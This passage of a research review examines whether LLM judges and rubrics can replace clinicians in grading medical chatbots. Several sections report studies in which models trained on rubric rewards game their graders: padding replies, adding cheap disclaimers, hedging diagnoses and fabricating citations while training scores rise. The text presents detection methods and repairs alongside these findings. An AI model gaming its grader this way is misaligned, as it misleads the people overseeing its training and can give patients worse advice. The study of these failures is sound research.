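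Two mental health studies used yes/no criteria instead of ratings. Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, adapted 16 messages from published descriptions of patients with psychosis and collected replies from four chatbots. Two people graded the 64 replies on seven criteria and then settled their disagreements. The kappa between the two raters was 0.80 before that discussion. Against their consensus, a jury of three models reached 0.74, and the best single judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 0.75. Psychologists and psychiatrists helped write the criteria, but neither rater had clinical training, so the study can't show how the jury compares with clinicians.

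The jury's kappa varied widely by criterion. It was 0.97 for whether the reply failed to suggest professional help, which is easy to check, but 0.34 for whether the reply encouraged or embellished the user's delusion. Encouragement is sometimes obvious, as when a user described green shadows that were trying to kill them and Llama suggested building a protective barrier that could be "physical or metaphysical". In many other cases, it can be hard to tell encouragement from sympathy.

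*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) reports the best recent result for this view. The test contains 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm, each with its own rubric, which clinicians heavily revised from a machine-written draft. Three licensed clinicians graded replies in 75 conversations. A jury of three models agreed with the individual clinicians more than the clinicians agreed with one another, with an average kappa of 0.73 compared with 0.64. Rein and colleagues chose this jury because it scored highest of 455 combinations, which could have inflated the result, but the kappa was still 0.73 when they tested the selection on held-out conversations. They don't conclude that the jury has more expertise than the clinicians, because a majority vote of three judges removes some of the noise in a single verdict. Still, unlike OpenAI's check, this one covers criteria written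 for individual conversations.

Comparing a jury of models and a single clinician against the same reference standard gives a fairer test. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025) did this for one narrow question, whether a summary of a patient's care contains a given key fact. The reference standard was the majority verdict of seven physicians. A jury of ten models agreed with that verdict at a kappa of 0.81, compared with 0.67 for a single physician. In a formal test, the jury was non-inferior, meaning that any shortfall was smaller than a margin set as acceptable. A cheaper jury of three models also passed this test.

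Results across the field are broadly encouraging but vary a great deal. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, reviewed 134 studies published up to February 2026 and summarized three common measures of agreement between judges and experts:

| Measure | Studies | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 13 | 0.66–0.96 | 0.83 |
| Cohen's kappa | 10 | 0.59–0.88 | 0.78 |
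| Correlation | 13 | 0.40–0.94 | 0.69 |

A median kappa of 0.78 is high, but it comes from only ten studies, and teams whose automated graders did badly may have been less likely to publish the figure. The medians alone also can't show that the graders match experts, because we would also need to know how well the experts in each study agreed with one another.

### What parity leaves open

An automated judge's agreement with experts depends on how researchers combine the experts' verdicts. *A Multiagent Summarization and Auto-Evaluation Framework for Medical Text* (Chen, Wen and Zulkernine, 2025) describes a system that summarizes medical text and checks its own output. Li and colleagues report that the judge in this study agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time, but with the majority only 51% of the time. Agreeing with at least one of several experts is easy. A judge with an independent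 50% chance of agreeing with each of three experts would agree with at least one of them on 87.5% of answers.

Agreement between human raters can also be too low to be a useful baseline. In *IndoNutriQA* (2026), a dietitian and two nutritionists rated 50 answers about clinical nutrition from 1 to 5. On safety, their average scores were 3.9, 4.7 and 2.9, and the kappa for the pair of raters used as the reference was 0.16. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the two automated judges tested, reached a kappa of 0.48 on safety. It should easily qualify by the parity argument, but *IndoNutriQA* recommends treating the safety scores as unvalidated and reports that both judges overstated how safe the answers were. The recommendation seems right, because when experts barely agree on what a score means, matching their level of agreement is weak evidence that a judge can recognize a dangerous answer.

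Even with a solid baseline, parity applies only to the judge, criteria and kinds of answer that the study tested. Li and colleagues describe a study in which Claude Opus 4.6 checked medical concepts with a kappa of 0.78, but the kappa fell to 0.24 when the researchers altered the concepts. A developer who tested only the unaltered concepts would have missed this drop. They also cite a study in which judges did worse in Kinyarwanda than in English.

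Switching to a newer judge can also undo parity. *MAM-AI* (2026), which describes a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, compared five judges on 6,853 HealthBench verdicts. GPT-5 marked criteria as met nearly 19 percentage points less often than the physicians did, while the largest open models were too lenient. The smaller gpt-oss-120b came closest, at 3.8 points below the physicians. A more capable model is not necessarily a better substitute for a physician, so a developer who upgrades the judge needs to repeat the check.

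Agreement figures also don't distinguish scattered errors from consistent ones. Suppose a clinician and an automated judge each agree with the consensus on 90 of 100 replies. The clinician's errors are occasional slips on all kinds of reply, while the judge's errors all come from marking down short replies. A second clinician would probably catch most of the first one's slips, but running the judge again would repeat its errors. Grading every answer reduces random error but doesn't remove this bias, so a chatbot that answers briefly would consistently lose points. Li and colleagues also warn that models from the same family may share blind spots, so a judge may miss errors that a related chatbot tends to make.

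Training a chatbot on the judge's scores makes it produce more of the replies that the judge overrates, so its replies become less like those clinicians used to check the judge. A kappa measured before training may not apply afterwards. None of these studies compared a judge's agreement with clinicians before and after such training.

### Validating one criterion at a time

Supporters of automated grading can accept these objections and make a narrower claim, that a judge can replace clinicians on the criteria it grades well. A developer can break quality down into specific, observable criteria, test the judge on each, and leave clinicians to grade the rest. Reese and colleagues chose yes/no criteria partly because an earlier mental health study, which used broad criteria and a 10-point scale, had found very little agreement between judges and people. Under this approach, their jury could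 take over checking for referrals, but clinicians would still check for embellished delusions.

The evidence mostly supports this reply. Li and colleagues found that judges generally did better on well-defined tasks than on open-ended ones. One judge that checked 13,290 statements about patients' hospital stays agreed with experts 89% of the time, compared with 73% in a study of mental health counseling. A precise criterion also seems to reduce how much a judge needs to know, because checking whether a reply names a crisis service is easier than knowing that it should. Llama 4 Maverick had the lowest score of the 25 chatbots in *DistressBench* and often failed to recognize that a user was in crisis, but it was on the jury that agreed most closely with clinicians.

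This approach still depends heavily on clinicians, who have to choose the criteria and supply the verdicts for the check. This is practical for seven general criteria, but not for all 48,562 in HealthBench, where two physicians grading ten replies on each would have to make nearly a million judgments. Rein and colleagues dealt with this problem by checking a sample of about 10% of their conversations, chosen to represent the different kinds. This is a reasonable compromise, but it measures how well the jury does on average and could miss a few criteria on which the jury does badly.

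Validating each criterion doesn't validate the total score, which also depends on the weights and on what the criteria cover. A judge could apply every criterion correctly and still give a high total to a reply that clinicians would reject. Rein and colleagues' jury agreed well with clinicians on the individual criteria, but they acknowledge having only weak evidence that their total score tracks clinicians' overall judgment of whether a reply is adequate. Before using such a total as a reward, a developer would need to compare it with clinicians' verdicts on whole replies.

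## The view that scores stop tracking quality once a model is trained on them

A developer could find that the total score follows clinicians' verdicts closely and still train a worse chatbot with it, because the comparison covers replies from before training, and training changes the replies. A grading error that affects 2% of replies at first, such as rewarding the words "see a doctor", may affect most of them after a few hundred training steps.

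On this view, training selects for whatever raises the score. The score can therefore stop tracking quality even if the judge is good on average and the model has no intention to cheat.

In the simplest case, the reward doesn't measure medical content at all. *Self-Rewarded Reinforcement Learning for Better-Structured Medical Explanations in Small Language Models* (2026) describes a reward for length and structure with no term for correctness. Answers became longer and more structured in every run, and a long, well-organized but wrong answer could have earned full marks. Rewards that check medical content can also fail. In *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026), models learned to add rare diseases to every case because a few unusual training cases had rewarded this. They also learned to give vague diagnoses, which the checking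 program accepted as matches for many different diseases. The researchers added a penalty for both behaviors. A diagnosis now counts as too vague if it also matches most of the wrong alternatives listed for that case.

### Two curves that separate

Economists call a version of this problem Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart's 1975 work on monetary policy. Under this law, a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect for language models in 2023. They tracked the score used in training (the proxy) alongside a more trusted score not used in training (the gold score). The proxy kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

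Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found the same pattern with medical rubrics. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, both graded the model's replies to HealthBench's difficult subset. Both scores rose at first. Around step 240, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% and began to fall, while GPT-4o-mini's score climbed to 72%. The gap between the two scores grew from 29 points to 44. Late in training, the model earned 98% of the available reward on its training questions.

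A stricter judge would give lower scores throughout, but a constant difference in strictness can't make one curve fall while the other rises. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the curves might diverge because the stronger judge makes different errors as the model's style changes. The medical decline was also fairly small. The stronger judge's score averaged 28.2% over steps 400 to 600, three points below its peak. In a parallel run on science questions, it fell by more than 20 points.

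These curves show that a score can stop tracking quality, but they don't show why. Three faults can cause this, and each needs a different repair: the grader can misapply the rubric, the rubric can leave something out, or easy points can offset a serious failure in the total.

### When the grader makes mistakes

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues measured how much of a model's apparent progress came from grading errors. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, another small Alibaba model, on about 12,500 medical questions, each with its own rubric. GPT-4o-mini graded one training run, and the more accurate gpt-oss-120b graded another. Every 25 steps, the training grader and a panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) scored the same replies to 300 test questions against the same rubrics, so any difference in score had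 to come from the graders.

Their main measure, the exploitation rate, covers only the criteria that the model has just started to earn:

exploitation rate = Σ w·N·J / Σ w·N

Here w is a criterion's weight. N is 1 if the training grader credits the criterion now but did not at the previous check, and 0 otherwise. J is 1 if all three panel members reject it. If the model has gained credit for criteria worth 20 points since the previous check, and the panel unanimously rejects 13 of those points, the rate is 65%.

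That is roughly what happened with the weak grader. In medicine, the rate rose from 39% early in training to 65%. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 21%, with no upward trend. When the models had 14 billion and 32 billion parameters instead of 7 billion, the rate under the weak grader also began near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

The rate can rise because false credits become more common or because real improvements run out, leaving mostly errors among the new credits, so a rising rate doesn't mean that the model is getting worse overall. The panel's own scores help distinguish these two causes. Under the weak grader, they rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then slipped to 0.36. The model's HealthBench score similarly rose from 0.214 to 0.293 and then fell to 0.277, while the run with the strong grader reached 0.316. By these measures, training with a weak grader still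 helped, but the later steps undid some of the gain while the training score kept rising.

Mahmoud and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 explain why the grader was wrong in each of 53,447 false credits from the medical and science runs, and sorted the explanations into three types. The examples here are invented.

| Type of error | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Crediting part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | "Asks the baby's age and explains why it matters" earns credit for the question alone |
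| Treating something implied as stated | 34.6% | "States that antibiotics don't treat viruses" earns credit for "This is probably a virus, so rest and drink plenty" |
| Accepting something related but imprecise | 29.4% | "Names lisinopril as the likely cause" earns credit for a general remark about blood pressure pills |

The weak grader made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but in almost the same proportions, so better graders seem to make the same kinds of mistakes less often.

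These results also bear on whether a judge that agrees well enough with clinicians can replace them. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the graders with medical experts' labels on about 3,200 pairs of replies and criteria. GPT-4o-mini reached a macro-F1 of 76.3 and gpt-oss-120b reached 80.2, while the best panel member reached 80.9. Based on these figures alone, a developer might reasonably choose GPT-4o-mini, which is much cheaper to run. But the developer could not easily tell from the four-point difference how differently the two models would behave as training graders.

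A judge's accidental errors are hard to study because it has many at once. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately introduced one. They trained Qwen3-4B on HealthBench with an ordinary judge's score plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever the reply had a chosen irrelevant feature, such as particular words, a blessing or self-praise. Since they recorded the ordinary score separately, they could see when the model began optimizing for the bonus.

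The untrained model scored 42.8 on HealthBench, and training without a bonus raised this to 47.4. Training with a bonus for particular words gave 44.4, with one for blessings 43.2, and with one for self-praise 36.1, which is below the untrained model's score. This is good causal evidence that an error in the judge can lower the trained model's score, although a bonus of 0.5 is probably larger than most accidental errors.

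The model didn't find every planted error. A bonus for an unusual format had no effect on the medical runs within the time allowed. When the model did find a bonus, it took between 68 and 460 steps. It was quickest when the rewarded feature was already about as common in good replies as in bad ones, and slowest when it was more common in bad replies, so the two parts of the reward initially conflicted. A short trial run that shows no reward hacking is therefore weak evidence that a longer one will be safe.

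### Repairs for grading errors

A stronger grader is the obvious fix and, judging by the exploitation rates, removes most of the problem. But according to Yang and colleagues, their stronger grader costs at least 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini, and training requires grading every reply at every step.

Stopping at the right time is cheaper, but the training score can't show when that is, because it goes on rising. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal called the self-internalization gap, which doesn't need a grader at all. The model first writes ten replies to each question with the rubric in its instructions. The program then calculates how probable the model finds each of those replies with the rubric present and with the rubric removed:

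gap = average log-probability without the rubric − average log-probability with it

Both averages are per token (a token is a word or part of one), so long replies don't count for more. The gap is normally negative because a reply written with the rubric provided is more probable when the rubric is provided. It moves toward zero as the model learns to write such replies without the rubric.

Within each run, the gap's correlation with the panel's score was between 0.91 and 0.97. In the medical run with the weak grader, the gap and the panel's score both peaked at step 250, while the training score was highest near the end. The researchers could therefore have used the gap to decide when to stop training. It can't reveal a fault in the rubric itself, though, because its target is a reply written to satisfy that rubric.

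Yang and colleagues suggest making the reward less predictable. At each training step, their program drops a random share of the criteria, usually 30% or 50%, and scores all replies to the same question on the rest. A habit that exploits one criterion then adds nothing to the score when that criterion is missing, while a generally better reply usually still scores well.

With half the criteria dropped, the stronger judge's average score for Qwen3-8B over steps 400 to 600 was 30.1%, compared with 28.2% without dropout. The share of criteria that GPT-4o-mini credited and the stronger judge rejected was 37.2%, compared with 40.4%. These improvements are small and come from one run per setting. The peak scores were nearly the same, at 31.5% with dropout and 31.2% without it. A developer who could stop training at the peak would therefore do about as well without dropout, which is most useful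 when the peak can't be identified.

Dropping criteria works less well when a rubric has redundant criteria. If two criteria ask for the same thing and the program drops each with a probability of 50%, both disappear only 25% of the time. Grouping similar criteria and dropping them together gave better results in medicine and science. Dropping 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than dropping none, probably because too little of the rubric remained. Neither method helps if the rubric omits the quality that the model is losing.

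### When the rubric leaves something out

To test for missing criteria, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the untrained model's replies to 500 questions with those of the medical model trained with the strong grader. The same three panel members judged the replies twice. With the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions, but without it they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%.

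The judges also rated the replies from 1 to 7 without the rubric:

| Quality | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The trained model's replies were nearly three times as long. The rubrics rewarded this, because 90.2% of their weight was for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a type of formatting. Only 8.6% was for avoiding something, including 3.6% for containing no errors. A rubric's author can list the facts a good answer should contain, but not every way an answer can mislead. During training, the share of "include" criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of "avoid" criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain, from 25.6% to 60.4%, was on safety disclaimers,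 which are among the easiest things to add.

Longer replies contained more false claims, mainly because they contained more claims overall. Among replies to the same question, those that met more of the "include" criteria tended to have more errors, but the proportion of their claims that were wrong was nearly the same. A patient might still be worse off, because one false statement about a dose can matter more than several true ones.

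The size of the reversal depends partly on the instructions to the judges. In the comparison without the rubric, judges were told to pay special attention to factual correctness and to prefer a short, accurate reply to a long list with several errors. This is sensible, but it disfavors the kind of reply that training had produced. The rubrics mattered too. On HealthBench, where about 22% of the weight is for avoiding something, the overall rating fell only from 4.64 to 4.41. This fits the explanation that missing "avoid" criteria caused the decline, though Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test it by changing the rubrics.

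### When easy points offset a missed decision

Even when a rubric includes the most important point and the grader applies the rubric correctly, the worse answer can get the higher total. On a ten-criterion rubric for replies to a parent who writes "My baby has a fever," a long reply that covers everything except the rule for young babies could outscore a short one that covers when to get help and little else.

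| Criterion | Points | Short reply | Long reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| **When to get help** | | | |
| Says that a baby under three months needs urgent assessment | 10 | ✓ | |
| Lists signs that need an ambulance | 3 | ✓ | ✓ |
| Lists signs of dehydration | 3 | ✓ | ✓ |
| Says when to call back | 3 | ✓ | ✓ |
| **Care at home** | | | |
| Suggests fluids | 3 | | ✓ |
| Advises against cold baths | 3 | | ✓ |
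| Explains how to take a temperature | 3 | | ✓ |
| **Explanation** | | | |
| Explains what causes a fever | 3 | | ✓ |
| Explains seizures caused by fever | 3 | | ✓ |
| Uses plain language | 3 | ✓ | ✓ |
| **Sum, out of 37** | | **22 (0.59)** | **27 (0.73)** |
| **Grouped score, out of 37** | | **19 (0.51)** | **18 (0.49)** |

With the usual rubric sum, the long reply scores well above the short one, even though the decision it misses is worth more than three times as much as any other criterion. The last row shows a possible fix, in which a group earns its points only if the reply meets every criterion in it. The short reply keeps the 19 points for the group on when to get help, and the long one loses all of them. The short reply then scores higher, but only slightly, because the group scores are still added together.

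Grouping also changes how much a model gains by improving. Suppose the model mentions the rule for young babies 10% of the time and meets each of the other three criteria in that group 90% of the time, independently. Under the sum, always stating the rule gives an expected score 10/37, or 0.27, higher than never stating it. Under grouping, the difference is the whole group's 19/37 times the chance that the model meets the other three criteria, or 0.37. The gain from listing signs of dehydration falls from 0.08 to 0.04, because the model usually omits the rule for young babies and so fails the group anyway.

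*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests this idea on real rubrics by training Qwen3-4B for 300 steps and scoring it on HealthBench for coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the share of a case's own rubric points that the reply earns, which is close to what training rewarded. Appropriateness is the score on the physicians' consensus criteria, which were not used in training. These criteria measure whether the reply gets the main decision right for the user. Training on the usual summed reward raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1, but appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Most of the fall came in the first 50 steps.

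The average reply grew from about 3,000 characters to nearly 12,000 after training. In one test case, the entire prompt was "My baby has a fever." The trained model answered with 10,890 characters and failed both consensus criteria, one of which requires that advice to seek emergency care not be lost in a long text. In another case, the instruction to call 911 first appeared more than 2,000 characters into the reply.

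#### Testing the reward before training

The researchers also showed that a developer can detect this incentive without training anything. They took the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases, edited them in specific ways and recorded how each edit changed the reward on a 100-point scale:

| Edit | Usual sum | Same criteria, grouped | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
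| Add an unnecessary high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key recommendation | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Reword without changing the meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

Under the usual sum, an answer can lose its most important advice, gain one medical term and score more than six points higher. The last row indicates the noise, since even harmless rewording changes the reward by about a point.

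The researchers tried to fix this with a method called ProRubric. A language model sorts each rubric's criteria into two to five groups and rewrites each group as a short description. Each description ends with a condition that fails the whole group, such as delaying urgent care. The judge then gives one verdict per group. With this method, the unnecessary test lowers the score considerably, but deleting the key recommendation still lowers it by only 2.2 points, which is less than one would want.

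#### What changed the result

The researchers trained the same model with several other rewards to find out what caused the fall:

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Characters per reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Usual sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Sum, with half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Sum, with critical criteria weighted three times as much | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
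| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| One overall rating of the whole checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| Sum, plus one criterion on appropriateness | 34.2 | 33.7 | 10,600 |
| ProRubric, plus the same criterion | 43.1 | 35.3 | 9,200 |

Shortening replies and increasing weights made almost no difference, which is evidence against reply length and weighting as explanations for the loss. Grouping the same criteria recovered about a third of the loss. But asking the judge for a single rating of the whole checklist worked as well as ProRubric, so all-or-nothing groups don't seem to be essential. The benefit seems to come from no longer adding up separate scores for each criterion.

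Every version in the table still scores well below the untrained model on appropriateness. ProRubric's replies are still more than three times as long as the untrained model's, because extra material can earn points in another group. The untrained model isn't ideal either, since its short, cautious answers omit most of what the rubrics require.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* presents the sum as the main cause, whereas Mahmoud and colleagues blame missing criteria. The table supports both explanations. Adding one criterion for answering the question, staying on topic and suiting the user helped the plain sum about as much as regrouping did, and the two changes together worked better than either alone. The comparison slightly overstates the benefit of the added criterion, because it is nearly the same as the consensus criteria used in the test.

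The best result came from fine-tuning the untrained model, without a reward, to imitate a published set of replies, each the best of six by rubric score. Appropriateness rose to 66.3, and the score on HealthBench's case-specific criteria was about the same as ProRubric's, but the model lost almost six points on medical exam questions. Using a rubric once to choose among a few replies apparently did little harm, whereas optimizing against the same kind of rubric for hundreds of steps did a great deal. This fits the view that the harm comes from prolonged optimization, though the quality of the published replies may also have helped.

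### When an average hides the damage

A composite can also conceal a decline in one of its components. In *MedAgent-R1*, Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026) trained a model to search medical guidelines, drug information and research abstracts, then answer a question and cite its sources. They trained it first by imitation, then by reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers only. Accuracy rose from 69.6% to 74.6%, but the share of claims with a fabricated citation rose from 16.5% to 31.8%. A claim counts as fabricated here if it cites nothing or none of its cited sources supports it.

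Chen and colleagues give the example of an answer that recommends the right heart drug but says it reduced cardiac events by 38%, when the trial found 14%. The reward checks only the recommendation, so the model can answer from memory and add citations afterwards. They tested this by replacing the search results with irrelevant ones. Accuracy fell by 5 points for the model trained only on correct answers, compared with 17 for a model trained to rely on its sources.

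They also had GPT-5.5 score the answers on five qualities from 0 to 5 and averaged the scores:

| Quality | Before accuracy-only training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 3.78 | 4.38 |
| Relevance | 3.55 | 3.85 |
| Support from sources | 3.25 | 2.82 |
| Consistency | 3.42 | 4.20 |
| Avoiding overclaiming | 3.10 | 3.00 |
| **Average** | **3.42** | **3.65** |

Anyone who saw only the average would conclude that the model had improved. The average wasn't the training reward here, but gains in three components of a composite reward can likewise offset losses in the other two.

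To repair this, Chen and colleagues made credit for a correct answer conditional on its citations, much as Doctor-R1 cancels the reward for an unsafe turn:

reward = A × G + 0.5F + 0.2V − 0.1C

A is 1 if the answer is correct, and G, the gate, is 1 only if a separate model finds that every claim has adequate support in a source it cites. F is the average level of support, or −0.5 if any claim fails. V is the share of searches that returned something relevant, and C is the number of searches divided by eight, capped at 1.

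A correct answer after two relevant searches, with an average support of 0.9, earns 1 + 0.45 + 0.2 − 0.025, or about 1.63. If one claim lacks support, the reward drops to about −0.08. A wrong answer with well-supported claims earns about 0.63, which is more than a correct answer with one unsupported claim. Without the gate, that correct answer would earn about 0.93, more than the wrong one.

With the full reward, fabrication fell to 4.7% and accuracy was 75.1%, slightly higher than with the accuracy-only reward. Fabrication was 12.8% without the gate but with F still in the formula. The full reward is the most successful of the repairs described here, probably because a program can check each claim against a specific text. The gate doesn't establish that the source is right or that the answer suits the patient. There is also no equally simple check for whether a reply is kind or gets to the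 point.

### How much the result depends on the judge

Most of the evidence that training made answers worse comes from other language models. Physicians wrote the consensus criteria that *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* uses for appropriateness, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro decided whether each reply met them. The researchers also tried two other judges:

| Judge | Appropriateness before training | After training on the usual sum |
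|---|---|---|
| Doubao-lite (same family as the training judge) | 78.0 | 69.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.1 | 26.0 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 33.7 | 14.4 |

All three found a decline, so its direction seems fairly certain, but its size ranges from 8 to 28 points. DeepSeek's agreement with physicians on these criteria, measured by macro-F1, was 0.62, close to the average physician's 0.65, but that check used replies from other models, not from this training run. Training also increased disagreement between the judges. Doubao-lite credited but DeepSeek rejected 27.5% of all positive consensus criteria before training and about 45% afterwards. At least one judge must therefore have become less reliable on the new replies, and only people reading those replies could show which.

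The panel in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* has a similar limitation. Medical experts checked its verdicts on individual criteria, using replies from older GPT-4 models, but they didn't check the more surprising result, its overall preference for the untrained model.

Clinicians were more directly involved in *MedAgent-R1*. Two physicians checked 300 cited claims against their sources and agreed with GPT-5.5's verdicts 91.3% of the time (kappa 0.82). They found unsupported claims in 29.9% of the sample from the accuracy-only model and 5.2% from the model with the gate. The sample deliberately overrepresented claims that GPT-5.5 had flagged, so these percentages don't estimate the true rates, but they confirm a large difference between the models. The physicians judged only whether a source supports a sentence, not whether the answer would help a patient.

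The main evidence against this view comes from Google's ResidencyRL, where physicians who compared whole consultations usually preferred the trained model. ResidencyRL's reward already deducted points for long conversations, invented information and contraindicated advice, which are close to the gaps the rubric studies found, and it used a much stronger judge. Training on a composite therefore doesn't always make answers worse by clinicians' standards. The same physicians might also have rejected the 10,890-character reply about the baby's fever, but clinicians in the rubric studies weren't asked to compare whole replies from before and after training.

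## The view that clinician judgment is itself an uncertain standard

Clinicians might not have settled the question by comparing whole replies either, because they often disagree with one another. If one physician accepts a reply and another rejects it, any yes-or-no score must contradict one of them. On this view, when an automated score differs from a clinician's verdict, the difference isn't evidence against the score until someone shows the clinician was right.

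Clinicians' judgments were inconsistent before chatbots existed. Borgohain and Mariathas cite studies of breast biopsies in which pathologists' diagnoses were concordant 75% of the time, but only 48% for atypia, a borderline finding. When pathologists read the same atypia slides again, they repeated their first diagnosis in only 53% of cases.

Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position*, apply the argument to HealthBench. They took the 5,105 cases in which GPT-4.1 and two physicians had each judged whether a reply was free of factual errors:

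| | Both physicians: no errors | Physicians disagree | Both physicians: errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1: no errors | 3,175 | 1,050 | 246 |
| GPT-4.1: errors | 221 | 208 | 205 |

The two physicians agreed on 75% of these cases, and GPT-4.1 agreed with an individual physician on 79%. But nobody established independently which replies contained errors. All three graders agreed on 66% of the cases. Suppose they were right on all of those. If GPT-4.1 was wrong on all the other cases, its accuracy was 66% and the physicians' was 88%. If it was right on all the others, its accuracy was 100% and the physicians' was 79%. Neither extreme is likely, but the agreement figures are compatible with both.

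The physicians' 75% is also less impressive than it sounds, because the counts imply a kappa of only about 0.26.

### Where the disagreement comes from

Borgohain and Mariathas analyzed OpenAI's published set of 60,896 physician judgments, in which physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. To find out why, Borgohain and Mariathas counted "met" as 1 and "not met" as 0, and fitted this model:

verdict = overall average + physician effect + criterion effect + remainder

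Differences in how lenient physicians are in general account for 2.4% of the variance in verdicts, while differences in how easy the criteria are to meet account for 15.8%. A typical physician's pass rate is about 7 percentage points away from the average of 76%, and a typical criterion's is about 17 points away. Replacing a few harsh graders would therefore do little to reduce disagreement. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven outliers, disagreement fell by 0.06 percentage points.

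The remaining 81.8% is harder to interpret. Suppose one physician accepts a reply about chest pain and another rejects it. The second physician may always be stricter about chest pain, so the disagreement would recur in similar cases. Or she may have misread a sentence and would accept the reply tomorrow, which would make the disagreement a matter of chance. Researchers could separate these explanations by having physicians grade the same case twice, but no physician did. Also, 94.1% of the cases had exactly two graders, so most disagreements are one against one. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest, from the pathology results, that chance might account for 20% to 40% of the remainder, but they have no data to test this.

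The remainder includes more than disagreement between physicians. Because the model has no term for the individual reply, the remainder also includes differences between replies that both physicians recognized. The disagreement rate gives a rough way to remove these differences. For yes-or-no verdicts, the variance between physicians who grade the same case is half the rate at which pairs disagree, or about 0.11, while the total variance is 0.18. Disagreement between physicians therefore makes up about 60% of the variation, which is still a lot but well below 81.8%.

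Borgohain and Mariathas had little success predicting which cases would divide physicians. None of the 300 pairs of medical specialties differed significantly in how much physicians disagreed. A model that used the full text of each case did no better than chance.

Physicians disagreed most on borderline answers. The disagreement rate was 1.9% where their verdicts were almost all favorable and 38.5% where fewer than half were. Part of this pattern is arithmetic, because a pass rate can be near 50% only if some verdicts differ. The pattern remained in an analysis that avoided most of this circularity, but it explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

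Second, physicians disagreed more when the user's message left out information. A separate group of physicians had already labeled some of the prompts by the kind of uncertainty they involved:

| Uncertainty in the prompt | Cases | Physicians disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Real medical uncertainty only | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |

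Physicians disagreed 28.0% of the time when context was missing and 13.2% of the time when there was no uncertainty, an odds ratio of about 2.55. Real medical uncertainty had no detectable effect, with an odds ratio of 1.01. This is likely because physicians can agree that the right reply to an unsettled question is to explain that the evidence is unsettled. But if a parent writes "My baby has a fever" without giving an age, one physician may picture a ten-month-old and another a six-week-old.

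A test case should state the baby's age unless it is meant to test whether the chatbot asks questions. If it is, the case should leave the age out, and the criterion should specify what earns credit, such as "asks the baby's age before suggesting a medicine". Test writers don't need to avoid topics on which the medical evidence is divided. Specific criteria also seem to help, since rankings in *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026) were more reproducible when based on narrow, case-specific items than on broad ones, such as whether the doctor explained things clearly.

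Borgohain and Mariathas are cautious about how much rewriting the prompts would achieve, because the uncertainty labels explain only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement. The practical effect could be larger than that figure suggests. If disagreement on the prompts with missing context fell to 13.2%, the overall rate for the labeled cases would fall by nearly a third, from 19% to 13%. That is a best case, and nobody has tested it by rewriting the prompts. These prompts may also have had criteria that are harder to grade, since criteria about seeking context had the highest disagreement of any group, at 30.0%.

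### Clinicians who share a scoring tool

Clinicians can disagree even when they use the same detailed instructions. *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)* (Cornelisse, Kousa and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for grading medical AI, based on 69 publications and three rounds of comments from 23 experts. Clinicians answer ten questions about each output, on qualities such as accuracy, safety, empathy and recognition of uncertainty. They use a four-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", or choose "not applicable".

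Fifteen doctors and pharmacists tried the tool on 250 items: replies to health questions on Reddit (including 50 by physicians), AI-generated health images and videos, answers to pharmacy questions, and letters from oncologists to family doctors. Three or four of them rated each item, giving 9,600 ratings in total. Depending on the type of item, pairs of clinicians chose the same option between 30.8% and 53.4% of the time. Merging the two "agree" options and the two "disagree" options raised agreement to between 59.3% and 79.6%.

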